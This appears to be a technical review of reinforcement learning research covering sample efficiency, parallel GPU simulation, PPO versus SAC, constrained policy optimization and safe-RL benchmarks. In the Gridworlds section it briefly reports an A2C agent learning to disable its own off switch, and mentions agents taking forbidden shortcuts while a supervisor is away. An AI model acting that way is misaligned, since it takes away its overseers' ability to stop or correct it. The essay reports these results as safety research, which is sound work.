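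Korkmaz's Atari experiments suggest that, in practice, an agent that does better with many samples can do worse with few. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score, a 2016 agent called the dueling network had a median score of 23% after 100,000 steps. Three later agents, C51, QR-DQN and IQN, had medians between 5% and 9%, although they do better than the dueling network with 200 million frames. The result depends partly on the statistic, because C51 had a slightly higher mean than the dueling network, 31% to 29%.

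The best hyperparameter settings depend on the sample budget too. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) reports about 108,000 training runs with two agents, in which the best settings for Atari 100k mostly stopped being the best at 40 million frames. Whether a method works at all can also depend on the budget. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024) tests gradually removing connections from an agent's network during training. This brought no gain at 100,000 steps and a significant one at 40 million frames, so someone who tested it only on Atari 100k would have dropped it.

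### Dorner's measurements

Dorner began by warning that benchmark scores can rise without any improvement in sample efficiency when samples are easy to generate and the benchmark allows very many of them.

To separate the two, Dorner fixed a score and compared how many samples each new method needed to reach it. A method that needs $S$ samples has a sample efficiency of $1/S$, so halving the samples doubles the efficiency. Dorner took the numbers from training curves in published papers, noted the best result to date each time a new paper appeared, and fitted an exponential curve to those records.

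| Tasks | Time for sample efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Atari, median over 57 games | 10 to 18 months |
| Continuous control, given positions and speeds | 5 to 24 months (average 11) |
| Continuous control, given only images | 4 to 9 months (average 5) |

Sample efficiency improved quickly in these years, but sample budgets grew faster. The number of frames needed to match DQN's score halved about every 11 months, which is roughly a 44-fold reduction over five years. The largest budgets grew 450-fold in about the same period. Dorner also found that the best Atari scores doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and about every 23 months with a limit of 200 million. Dorner inferred that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples and the rest from better algorithms and more computation, but the trend lines are based on few data points.

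The doubling times are also uncertain. For the hardest Atari target, C51's score, the estimate ranges from about 1 to 43 months depending on how Dorner fitted the curve. The published curves also come from researchers who were mostly trying to get a high final score, so the early methods may have been able to learn from less data, as Rainbow was. If researchers simply began to care more about efficiency, the trend would overstate how much the algorithms improved. Dorner argues that this effect was probably not large, but acknowledges that much of the 2019 progress with very few samples came from retuning Rainbow.

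Almost all the gains came from off-policy methods. The gains were fastest on the image-based tasks, where efficiency was the explicit goal of many recent papers.

Dorner could not measure progress on physical robots because hardly anyone had published comparable results. One robot benchmark from 2018 had only 31 citations, and only one of the citing papers reported a result on it. This would fit with researchers preferring tasks whose steps take little time or money, though the fragility of robots and the difficulty of standardising them may also explain it.

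### Sample efficiency since 2020

Nobody seems to have extended Dorner's curves, so there is no comparable doubling time for recent years, but individual results show that progress continued. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (Schmidt and Schmied, 2021) came close to the original Rainbow's median score with 20 times less data, in 7.5 hours on one GPU. In 2023, the BBF agent passed human level on Atari 100k with a much larger network, frequent updates and periodic resets of part of the network.

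*DyMoDreamer* (2025), which like SimPLe learns a model of the game, reports a mean score of 157% of human level but a median of only 71%. A few very high scores raise the mean, but the agent is still well below human level in half of the games. Progress also differs greatly between games. In Boxing, SimPLe scored about 8 points after its two hours of play, while the agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 75. In Breakout, SimPLe scored 16 and the *NASDAQ* agent scored 17.

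Researchers now commonly use more computation to get better scores from the same two hours of play. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five copies of BBF and averaged their estimates. The score, an average over the middle half of all runs, rose from 84% of human level to 96%, and training took about eight times as much computation. They updated both the ensemble and the original BBF only twice per step, although BBF does best with eight updates, because more would have exceeded their computing budget. A single network of about the same total size as the ensemble scored 72%, lower than the original BBF, and took 14 times as much computation to train.

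### Prices and rules

The habit of using huge numbers of samples predates GPU simulation. DQN was trained on 200 million frames three years before Liang and colleagues used one GPU to train a simulated humanoid to run, and researchers were training Atari agents on tens of billions of frames before Isaac Gym and Brax appeared. But emulators on ordinary processors were already cheap. Dorner cites a 2019 system that could produce a billion frames of a three-dimensional game for 25 dollars. Cheap samples therefore influenced RL before GPU simulation, which extended their influence to robots and more complex games.

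Craftax is the clearest case of simulation speed influencing how many samples a benchmark allows. Matthews and colleagues say they chose a budget of one billion steps partly because a run would fit into an hour. But Craftax is only one benchmark, and they also set a small budget for it.

Atari 100k suggests that a benchmark's limit on samples can encourage research on sample efficiency even when samples are cheap. Steps in an Atari game cost almost nothing in 2019, yet a line of research developed around using few of them. *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) credits the benchmark with speeding up work on sample-efficient methods and lists more than a dozen that adopted it. The benchmark plausibly had this effect, but nobody has measured how much of that work would have happened without it.

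A less flattering explanation for the benchmark's popularity is that short runs finish sooner. Obando-Ceron and colleagues needed two to four hours for a run of 100,000 steps and one to two days for 40 million frames, and they tested more settings at the small budget because it took less computation. Researchers who want quick results might choose Atari 100k for that reason alone. But speed cannot be the whole attraction, because SimPLe took three weeks to train and Feigenbaum and colleagues' method brought an eightfold increase in computation.

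A small sample budget also does not make an agent explore safely. On Atari 100k, an agent can lose every life during its two hours of practice, and only its final score counts. To reward safe exploration in the same way, a benchmark would have to limit safety violations during training as strictly as Atari 100k limits steps.

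## Why parallel simulation favours some algorithms over others

Which method wins on a benchmark can depend on the sample budget and on how the simulator delivers experience. A parallel simulator runs thousands of robots at once and produces a few steps from each. PPO could use this data with few changes, while SAC and other off-policy methods needed substantial rework to compete. This matters for safety because researchers build many safety methods on these general-purpose algorithms.

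### One PPO update with 4,096 robots

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. They simulated 4,096 copies of it in Isaac Gym on one workstation GPU. Each PPO update went like this:

1. Every robot takes 24 steps under the current policy, which is about half a second of walking. Together they produce a batch of 98,304 samples.
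2. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come from each situation. PPO compares those predictions with what happened over the next few steps. The difference is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the critic expected.
3. PPO splits the batch into four mini-batches of 24,576 samples and adjusts the networks on each. It goes through the whole batch five times, which makes 20 adjustments.
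4. PPO discards the batch, and the robots carry on from where they stand under the new policy.

PPO can go through a batch five times because it limits how far the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. It adjusts the policy to raise the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big)$$

over the batch, where $A$ is an action's advantage and $\rho$ is the new policy's probability of choosing that action divided by the old policy's. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Once the new policy is 20% more likely to choose a good action, making it likelier still earns nothing more. After a few passes the batch has little left to teach.

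Rudin and colleagues ran 1,500 of these updates in under 20 minutes. That comes to 147 million simulation steps, or 34 days of walking, although no simulated robot walked for more than 12 minutes. Earlier controllers that also sensed the terrain had taken between 82 and 120 hours to train. The trained policy took a real ANYmal up and down stairs, at a reduced top speed because the robot's map of the ground was poor.

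An episode could last 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, and so span about 42 updates. Ordinary PPO can update before an episode ends because it uses the critic's prediction in place of rewards it has not yet received.

Even PPO could not benefit from as many robots as the GPU could simulate. The batch size is the number of robots times the number of steps each one takes, so with a fixed batch size, adding robots means each takes fewer steps. Rudin and colleagues found that PPO learned poorly when each robot took fewer than about 25 consecutive steps, because it needs rewards from several steps in a row to judge an action. They tried up to 16,384 robots, which leaves six steps each at the same batch size, and performance dropped sharply when the number got too high. Performance was also slightly worse with very few robots, probably because consecutive steps by one robot are similar. The best compromise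 was between 2,048 and 4,096 robots.

### Why the cycle keeps a GPU busy

A GPU works fastest when it applies one operation to many items at once, and nearly every part of the PPO cycle works this way. The simulator moves all the robots together, and the policy picks 4,096 actions in one pass. With large mini-batches, the learning step is computed as big matrix multiplications. Every batch also has the same shape, so the software can reuse the same block of memory.

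SAC needs far more memory than PPO because it keeps old data in a replay buffer. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained legged robots with both algorithms and gave SAC a buffer of five million samples. Their four-legged robots received 235 numbers as input at each step. If the buffer stores the inputs before and after every step as 32-bit numbers, it takes up more than nine gigabytes, while a PPO batch from their 8,192 robots needs about 0.2. Yet the buffer holds only about the last 12 seconds of data from each robot.

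SAC also spends more time on updates. Its critic learns from data collected by many past policies, and its targets depend on its own predictions, so it usually needs many small updates, each of which must finish before the next can start. In a simple implementation, the simulator is idle during these updates.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlashSAC* that methods that train a model of the environment and repeatedly plan with it need more computation at every training step, which often makes them hard to scale when wall-clock time matters. Using a learned model to check a robot's actions for danger before it takes them would add the same kind of computation.

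A simple formula shows when reusing data saves time. If simulation and learning take turns, a run lasts

$$T = N\left(\frac{1}{v} + u\,g\right)$$

seconds, where $N$ is the number of steps the method needs, $v$ the simulator's steps per second, $u$ the number of network updates per step and $g$ the seconds each update takes. Suppose an on-policy method needs 150 million steps, with one 10-millisecond update for every 5,000 of them. An off-policy method needs only 30 million steps, but it makes one 20-millisecond update for every 500.

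| Simulated steps per second | On-policy run | Off-policy run |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 88 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 150,000 | 22 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 750,000 | 8 minutes | 21 minutes |

The off-policy method is five times more sample-efficient in every row. This saves a lot of time in a slow simulator but almost none in a fast one, where the off-policy method spends nearly the whole run on its updates. If this account is right, PPO should do best on simple tasks that simulate quickly, and off-policy methods should do better as the physics takes longer to simulate or the task needs more data.

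### Off-policy methods in parallel simulators

Results since 2023 mostly fit that prediction. In *Parallel Q-Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether an off-policy method could use tens of thousands of environments. With 10,000 robots and a typical buffer of one million samples, new data replaces the whole buffer every 100 steps, leaving little old experience to learn from. They thought this might be a serious problem, but buffers of one to five million samples worked well, perhaps because thousands of robots produce varied data within a few steps.

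The PQL method is fast because it runs the simulator, trains the critic and trains the policy at the same time, in separate processes. PPO cannot easily do this, since it has to finish collecting data from the current policy before it updates. PQL also gives each robot a different amount of random exploration, so the researcher doesn't have to find one setting that works for all of them.

PQL or a variant of it learned fastest on five of six Isaac Gym tasks. It reached a 70% success rate in about 200 minutes on a harder task, in which a robot hand turns hundreds of different objects, roughly three times faster than PPO. The hand received 12 commands a second instead of the usual 60, so the simulator had to do more physics for every sample. Under the formula, this favours algorithms that reuse samples. PQL also needed fewer samples than PPO.

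*Speeding Up SAC with Massively Parallel Simulation* (Shukla, 2025) found a similar pattern without PQL's separate processes. It compared a carefully tuned SAC with a tuned PPO on four robot tasks. SAC was faster at picking up varied household objects and at inserting a peg into a hole. PPO solved the easiest task, picking up a cube, 50% faster. On the remaining task, a humanoid carrying a box, SAC outperformed PPO only with a change to how episodes restart. PPO had a software optimisation that SAC lacked, so the comparison may understate SAC's speed. Each result is an average over only three seeds.

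Off-policy methods have had some of their clearest wins on humanoid robots, which have many joints. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) adapted TD3, an off-policy relative of SAC, by running many environments in parallel and training on unusually large mini-batches of 32,768 samples. It solved a range of tasks from the HumanoidBench benchmark in under three hours on one A100, whereas earlier algorithms had failed at many of the benchmark's tasks after 48 hours. HumanoidBench does not run its physics on a GPU, so the team ran the environments on CPU cores. Parallel environments can therefore help an off-policy method even without a GPU simulator. In two GPU simulators, FastTD3 also took less time than PPO to train humanoids to walk, especially on rough ground.

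*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* extended this to humanoids with all their joints active. Its versions of SAC and TD3 trained the robots to walk on rough ground within 15 minutes on one gaming GPU, by which time they were well ahead of PPO. PPO performed worst when the simulation pushed the robot every one to three seconds. Simulating uneven ground was often the slowest part of training, and more network updates per simulated step usually shortened training.

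Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with more than 60 tasks in ten simulators. Their version of SAC performed about as well as PPO on four-legged robots and simple grippers, and reached higher scores in less time on humanoids and robot hands. It also cut training time from hours to minutes for a policy that they then moved to a real humanoid. *FastDSAC* (2026) continues the work on off-policy methods for humanoids, using a method from the same branch of RL as SAC.

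Most of these comparisons come from people presenting a new method, who probably put more effort into that method than into PPO. This uneven effort is harder to square with the pattern across tasks, because in several of the comparisons PPO reportedly matches or beats the new method on easy tasks.

### How the faster versions use their data

Off-policy methods became fast by giving up much of the data reuse that had set them apart. The average number of times a method trains on each sample equals its mini-batch size divided by the number of new steps collected per update. A conventional SAC setup makes one update per step with 256 stored samples, so it uses each sample about 256 times. The other rows apply the same formula to the published settings.

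| Method | New steps per update | Mini-batch | Average uses of each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional SAC | 1 | 256 | 256 |
| SAC, Shukla's default settings | 51 | 4,096 | 80 |
| SAC, Sabatini and colleagues | 983 | 8,192 | 8 |
| FlashSAC, Kim and colleagues | 512 | 2,048 | 4 |
| PPO, Rudin and colleagues | 4,915 | 24,576 | 5 |

FlashSAC trains on each sample slightly less often than PPO does. It can still mix old and new experience, and it uses a larger network than most versions of SAC to learn more from each update, but it is clearly designed for settings where samples are plentiful. This is the best evidence so far that abundant simulation changes how researchers design algorithms, including those from the family known for using data sparingly.

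The change may be easy to reverse. Seo and colleagues found that FastTD3 needed fewer samples when it made more updates per step, but training took longer. An engineer could train such a method quickly in simulation, then increase the updates per step on a real robot, where data is harder to collect. PPO has no comparable setting, because its data goes stale after a few passes. Sabatini and colleagues give this as a main reason for wanting SAC to work in parallel simulators, but they leave the transfer to a real robot for later work.

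### Hardware or tuning

If off-policy methods can compete, the hardware alone doesn't explain PPO's long dominance. Raffin (2025) looked for an explanation in *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, after noticing that many papers trained walking robots only with PPO.

Raffin began with a simple task in NVIDIA's simulator: making a four-legged robot called the A1 walk on flat ground. PPO solved it within five minutes. SAC with its default settings never improved, and the simulated robots flailed. The cause was a line of code that allowed commands from −100 to 100. At the top of that range, a joint would aim for a position about 1,432 degrees, or almost four full turns, from its normal one.

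The overly wide command range did not affect PPO. PPO initially draws commands from a bell curve around zero, so nearly all of them fall between −3 and 3, and even after training it used less than 5% of the range. SAC scales its commands to the full range the environment declares, so its first random movements were enormous and the robots fell over before they could learn anything. When Raffin cut the range to 3% of its size, gave SAC a network like PPO's and reduced its early exploration, SAC learned the task, though more slowly than PPO and with a slightly lower score.

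Many other papers and code libraries had the same wide limits, often because they built on the code that Rudin and colleagues had released. The limits were harmless for PPO but made its main rival look useless, and Raffin suspects that this discouraged people from trying other algorithms. The limits were only partly an error, since a policy sometimes commands an unreachable position to make a motor push harder, for example when recovering from a shove.

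The shared software also favoured PPO in a less visible way. When an episode ends because time has run out, the robot has not failed, so an algorithm should still count the reward the robot would have earned had it continued. Rudin and colleagues built this correction into their PPO and gained 10 to 20% more reward. To make the correction properly, SAC needs the robot's last state before the restart, but the standard interface passed on only the state after it. Sabatini and colleagues had to change the software to get the earlier state, as did the FastTD3 team.

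To test how much these details mattered, Sabatini and colleagues set the command range from each robot's joint limits, kept early movements small, fixed the time-out problem and trained the critic on five-step returns. With those changes, SAC matched PPO's final reward on five four-legged robots and beat it on two humanoids. The project page for *Bridging the Gap* describes the original problem as "a handful of fixable bugs". The experiment is good evidence that SAC's low scores had come from its settings and software, because the hardware, number of steps and reward functions stayed the same.

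SAC still took longer to train, and the paper describes that gap as structurally difficult to close. SAC needed larger networks, had several quantities to optimise, made ten times as many updates as PPO and used a learning rate a fifth of PPO's starting rate. FlashSAC was faster than PPO on humanoids, which suggests that the gap is smaller than this, at least on harder tasks. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so they don't show how much of the gap would remain if someone put the same effort into both algorithms on the same simple robot.

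Reward functions make it hard to compare algorithms fairly. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid with FastTD3 on a reward that others had tuned for PPO, and it walked with abrupt arm movements that made the policy unusable on a real robot. They adjusted the reward until FastTD3 walked smoothly. When they trained PPO on the new reward, it learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly to be useful. When researchers spend years tuning rewards for one algorithm, the resulting tasks suit that algorithm, and a benchmark built from those tasks favours it.

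Hardware seems to have given PPO a head start, since it worked at once on simple robots in very fast simulators, where it remains a strong choice. Much of its lead elsewhere comes from the tuning and shared code that followed. PPO also became popular partly because it worked even with poor settings, and Sabatini and colleagues still saw SAC's results vary more than PPO's between seeds. The evidence on why researchers stayed with PPO is mostly testimony. Raffin suggests that they chose the easiest option. Seo and colleagues attribute PQL's slow uptake to the complexity of its software, and Shukla thinks this may be part of the reason. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* adds that PPO is often the only algorithm that popular robot-learning libraries support.

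### A cost limit needs the whole episode

Constrained RL may not benefit fully from parallel simulation, even though many of its standard algorithms are on-policy. One of these, constrained policy optimization (CPO), requires the total constraint cost of a whole episode, but a parallel simulator produces short fragments of episodes.

Lim and Yoo studied this problem with episodes of 1,000 steps and an update every ten steps. If all the robots start together, they also finish together, once every 100 updates. In a run of 500 updates, the algorithm receives the total cost of an episode only about five times. Between those times, it has to use the most recent total.

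Even that total is misleading. A hundred successive policies each controlled ten steps of the episode, so the total doesn't measure how safe any one of them is. If the robot in the room of vases learns halfway through an episode to keep away from the tables, the total still includes everything it broke before then, and CPO will treat the improved policy as if it still broke as many. Similarly, a policy that has become reckless can still appear safe for dozens of updates.

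Lim and Yoo's solution uses staggered resets, a technique others had developed for ordinary RL. They divide the 1,000-step episode into 100 phases of ten steps. With 2,000 robots, 20 start at step 0, 20 at step 10, and so on up to step 990. After each update, every group moves on to its next phase, and the group that has reached the end starts again. Every batch then contains 20 robots in each phase, all acting under the current policy.

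The algorithm can now add up an episode's cost from the pieces. Without discounting, the estimate is

$$\hat{C} = \sum_{m=0}^{99} \bar{c}_m,$$

where $\bar{c}_m$ is the average cost that the robots in phase $m$ ran up during their ten steps. If the robots average a cost of 0.5 in each of the 30 phases spent near the vases and 0.1 in each of the other 70, the estimate is 15 + 7 = 22. No robot had to complete an episode under the current policy to produce that number.

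Two kinds of error remain. The batch is only a sample, so the estimate may be too low by chance. The robots in later phases also reached their current positions under older policies, and the current policy might have led them somewhere else. Lim and Yoo therefore add a margin for each and require

$$\hat{C} + \beta + \varepsilon \le b,$$

where $b$ is the cost limit, $\beta$ covers the sampling error and $\varepsilon$ covers the mismatch in starting positions. To calculate $\varepsilon$, they train a network to estimate how much more or less likely the current policy would be to reach each position. The sampling margin comes from a statistical inequality:

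$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2S^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{E}} + \frac{7R\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(E-1)}.$$

Here $E$ is the number of robots, $S^2$ is the variance of their individual estimates, $R$ is the largest value an estimate can take, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, which Lim and Yoo set to 5%.

Each robot runs for only a hundredth of an episode, so its estimate of the full episode's cost is its own cost multiplied by 100. Suppose that each step in a danger zone has a cost of 1, and that 1.5% of the robots spend all ten of their steps in one while the rest stay clear. Each robot in a danger zone then gives an estimate of 1,000, and the average over all robots is 15. With 2,000 robots, the sampling margin is 11.7 and the total is 26.7. With 8,000, the margin is 4.8 and the total is 19.8. If the limit is 25, the same behaviour fails the test with 2,000 robots and passes with 8,000, even before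 adding $\varepsilon$.

When samples take little compute, researchers can therefore use this kind of safety method to prove that a policy is within its limit without making the policy much more cautious than necessary.

### Results for constrained policy optimization

Lim and Yoo tested CPO on a navigation task in which a simple agent called Point moves towards a series of goals among eight hazard zones. Each step inside a zone adds 1 to the cost, which is limited to 25 per episode. The scene also contains a vase, but only the hazards add to the cost. The table gives averages over the last ten updates and eight seeds.

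| Resets | Safety margins | Environments | Reward | Cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 2,000 | 15.1 | 55.5 |
| Staggered | no | 2,000 | 14.6 | 27.1 |
| Staggered | yes | 2,000 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| Staggered | no | 8,000 | 21.2 | 27.0 |
| Staggered | yes | 8,000 | 18.8 | 21.2 |

Staggered resets alone roughly halved the cost with almost no loss of reward, but the cost was still slightly above the limit. Adding the margins brought it below. The margins also reduced reward by nearly half with 2,000 environments, because the policy had to stay far inside the limit, but by only about 11% with 8,000. The larger runs used 40 million steps instead of 10 million, so the fall in cost from 55.5 to 21.2 reflects both a better method and more data.

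A second task, with a car-like agent, gave similar results. The cost was 65.9 with ordinary resets and 2,000 environments, and 21.1 with staggered resets, margins and 8,000 environments.

Nearly all the benefit of the margins came from $\beta$. With 8,000 environments on the Point task, the cost was 27.0 using $\varepsilon$ alone, the same as with no margin, and 22.7 using $\beta$ alone. Lim and Yoo suggest that $\varepsilon$ might matter more on tasks where changes to the policy have a larger effect on where the robots end up.

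Taking the cost from a critic's predictions, much as PPO fills in missing rewards, was less reliable. On the Point task with 8,000 environments and both margins, the cost was 26.9, still over the limit, because $\beta$ covers sampling errors but not errors in the critic. A robot without a cost limit can tolerate small errors in predicted reward, but a small error in predicted cost can put a policy over its limit.

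Adding agents was generally a better way to enlarge the batch than lengthening the fragments. When Lim and Yoo quadrupled the batch on the Point task by simulating 8,000 agents instead of 2,000, the reward with margins was 18.8. When they kept 2,000 agents and lengthened each fragment to 40 steps, the reward was 16.4 and training took about a quarter longer. Staggering can slow data collection in some simulators. Shukla used a version of it in ordinary RL and found that it made data collection 40% slower on the peg task, because the simulator had to restart a few environments at almost every step.

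For the same number of steps, the parallel setup generally earned less reward than a conventional one that runs a few environments through complete episodes. But with 8,000 environments, it reached about the same reward in much less wall-clock time and kept closer to the cost limit. Time savings were similar for a simulated four-legged robot with limits on its balance, height and foot timing. Lim and Yoo's work thus makes safe RL faster by using more samples, as one would expect when simulated samples are easy to generate.

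Earlier safe RL experiments in Isaac Gym used short episodes, so they mostly avoided the problem of estimating an episode's cost from fragments. Researchers who wanted longer episodes had to solve that problem first, which helps explain why safe RL was slow to adopt parallel simulation.

The statistical guarantee applies to one policy at a time, and only if $\varepsilon$ covers the mismatch, which a learned estimate cannot ensure. With a 5% chance of error at each update, the sampling margin could be too small about 25 times in 500 updates. Even if the cost had been 21.2 from the start, about 850,000 of the 40 million steps in one run would have been inside a hazard zone.

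## What safety benchmarks measure, and what faster ones change

Designers of a safety benchmark have to define harm and decide whether to count it throughout training or only once the policy is finished. Whether 850,000 steps inside a hazard zone count against a method therefore depends on the benchmark. The main safe RL benchmarks since 2017 have made different choices. The newest runs on a GPU and gives each method far more training than the earlier ones did.

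### Small grids with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced nine tasks in which an agent moves one cell at a time on a grid no larger than ten by ten. In most of them, the agent loses a point for every step and earns 50 for reaching a goal. Each task also has a performance function, a second score hidden from the agent that reflects what the designers actually want.

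In one grid, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it will be stuck, or take a longer path and push it sideways, which leaves room to move it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses five of the grids as tests, lists a reward of 45 and a performance score of 35 for the short path, and 43 on both measures for the longer one. An agent that maximises only its reward will therefore take the harmful path.

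In other grids, harm means disabling an off switch or taking a forbidden shortcut while a supervisor is away. Only one grid tests safe exploration. In it, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water, which would break it. At every step, the robot receives its distance to the nearest water, which it is supposed to keep above zero while it learns.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents, the off-policy Rainbow and the on-policy A2C, for a million steps on each grid. Both learned to cross the island, but they entered the water more than 100 times because neither could treat the distance reading as a limit. The published results include a running total of those entries, which shows the harm done during training. The team also ran 20 seeds and discarded the worst quarter because A2C sometimes collapsed. This makes the average steadier but leaves out the runs that may matter most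 in safety research.

Neither kind of learning was safer in every test. A2C learned to press the button that disables its off switch, while Rainbow, after a small change to its code, was indifferent to interruptions. In another grid, a flask of whisky gives the agent five points but makes most of its later moves random. Rainbow drank it, because it learns the policy that would be best if followed exactly. An on-policy version of Rainbow learned from its own random moves and avoided the flask. If faster simulation moves researchers towards on-policy methods, some safety problems may become easier and others harder.

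### Why Safety Gym uses constraints

In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of robot tasks that run on MuJoCo. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explained why the field needed it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Because human behaviour and other complex systems are hard to simulate, they expected training to shift from simulators to the real world, where an agent's early mistakes could hurt someone.

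Safety Gym has three robots: the simple Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Eighteen of the environments contain things to avoid, including hazard zones, pillars, moving objects called gremlins and fragile vases. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the count of safety violations. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise one safe path.

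Ray and colleagues preferred a separate cost limit to a penalty inside the reward. A designer who subtracts points for each vase the robot hits has to guess how many, because nobody can work out the right number from the safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the robot will hit vases whenever that saves time, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Even when a fixed penalty eventually leads to a careful policy, it does nothing to keep costs within the requirement during training. Most safety requirements also have a level beyond which more caution brings no useful benefit, and a limit can state that level directly.

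Critics of this approach say it only moves the problem, because a badly designed cost function can be as dangerous as a badly designed reward. Ray and colleagues replied that researchers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they do reward functions. They also suspected that a rule against hitting people would carry over from one job to the next more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product. Their experiments used hand-written costs and did not test this conjecture.

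### Counting cost throughout training

The baselines in Safety Gym were PPO, its forerunner TRPO, a version of each with a cost limit, and CPO. All five are on-policy. The versions with a limit use the Lagrangian method, which turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - b\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty that changes during training. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so the designer does not have to guess it. But it starts to rise only after the agent has exceeded the limit. If $\lambda$ starts near zero, the agent begins as an ordinary reward maximiser, and on most tasks it will do some damage before the penalty catches up.

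Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds and a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. They recommended reporting the final policy's reward, its cost, and the cost rate:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total steps of training}}.$$

At a cost rate of 0.025, the average training episode just meets the limit. The table gives their results over all 18 environments, relative to PPO without a limit.

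| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The cost rate can change which method looks best. TRPO-Lagrangian was slightly better than PPO-Lagrangian on final reward and final cost, but PPO-Lagrangian did slightly less harm during training. Neither beats the other under the rules that Ray and colleagues proposed.

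CPO ended well above the cost limit, which Ray and colleagues blamed on approximation errors. On the Doggo tasks, both Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit but earned almost no reward, so the robot was safe mainly because it achieved very little.

Ray and colleagues noted that a much longer run can lower the cost rate by averaging out harm done early on. This weakness matters more as simulation gets faster. Suppose an agent has a cost rate of 0.1 for its first 2 million steps, while it is learning, and 0.02 after that. After 10 million steps its overall rate is 0.036, which fails the test. After 500 million steps it is 0.0203, which passes, although the agent has done about 28 times as much harm in total. A benchmark with long runs would therefore need to report total cost as well, at least for the period before the policy settles.

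Ray and colleagues doubted that their own baselines could solve the problem. They wrote that standard model-free methods without a replay buffer are "fundamentally limited" on this problem, because agents trained this way must keep having accidents to learn about them. They considered model-based methods and methods with a memory of past experience especially promising. These methods gain least from very fast simulators.

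### Safety-Gymnasium and the finished policy

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updates and extends Safety Gym. It keeps the three robots and the main hazards, and adds a racing car, a four-legged ant, and tasks with several agents or camera images. A new group of tasks rewards a robot for running forward but adds 1 to the cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. The comparison covers 16 algorithms and 54 environments, again with a cost limit of 25. The paper lists a batch size of 20,000 steps for single-agent methods, but not the total length of a run.

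The main tables give the reward and cost of trained policies over ten evaluation rounds, so cost during training does not affect a method's score. On the speed-limit tasks, the trained PPO-Lagrangian policies had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than PPO. Ji and colleagues analysed training separately, sorting episodes by how far their cost was from the limit, and found that PPO-Lagrangian swung between very unsafe and very safe behaviour more than CPO did. They also noted that a higher starting penalty makes exploration safer but can interfere with the task.

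*Bullet-Safety-Gym*, another benchmark suite from the period, measures policies by a cost limit. It can be used to study safe exploration, though its documentation puts that subject outside its scope. *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym with more algorithms, robots and types of constraint. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares methods for driving tasks that allow no violations. These methods include an off-policy Lagrangian method and one that switches to a recovery policy near danger.

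Some researchers have proposed finer measures of harm. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a safe RL software library, looks at the largest violation during training and at how often costs stay below the limit. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) objects that an expected total treats a few severe events like many mild ones. Its metric is based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row during training. A robot that brushes ten vases at separate times, for one step each, has the same cost in Safety Gym as one that leans on a single vase for ten steps, but the second does worse on this metric.

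Safety-Gymnasium gave training harm a smaller role than Safety Gym had, perhaps because researchers were training in simulation anyway and mainly wanted to know whether the finished policy was safe. This explanation is more likely than cheap simulation, because most of the benchmark's tasks still ran on CPUs, and the software already computes a cost at every step, so adding up those costs takes almost no extra time. Ji and colleagues repeated the prediction that training would move into the real world, but their benchmark left out most constraints that involve people, which they acknowledged as a limitation.

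### CRAX brings safety tasks to the GPU

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) argues that slow simulation has held back safe RL. According to the paper, GPU simulators had sped up many other branches of RL, but most safe RL still ran on CPUs. The exceptions included Safety-Gymnasium's tasks for a pair of robot hands, which run in Isaac Gym and limit how far the finger joints may bend. CRAX, released in June 2026, runs whole training loops on the GPU version of MuJoCo.

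The benchmark has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. Three involve moving among hazards: reaching goals, pushing a block to a goal, and circling a point without leaving a permitted area. In the others, a humanoid runs under a speed limit or crouches below a ceiling, a six-legged "spider" walks without putting certain feet down, a two-legged walker steps around hazards, and a robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding hazards. Depending on the task, the benchmark counts each unsafe step equally or gives larger violations more weight.

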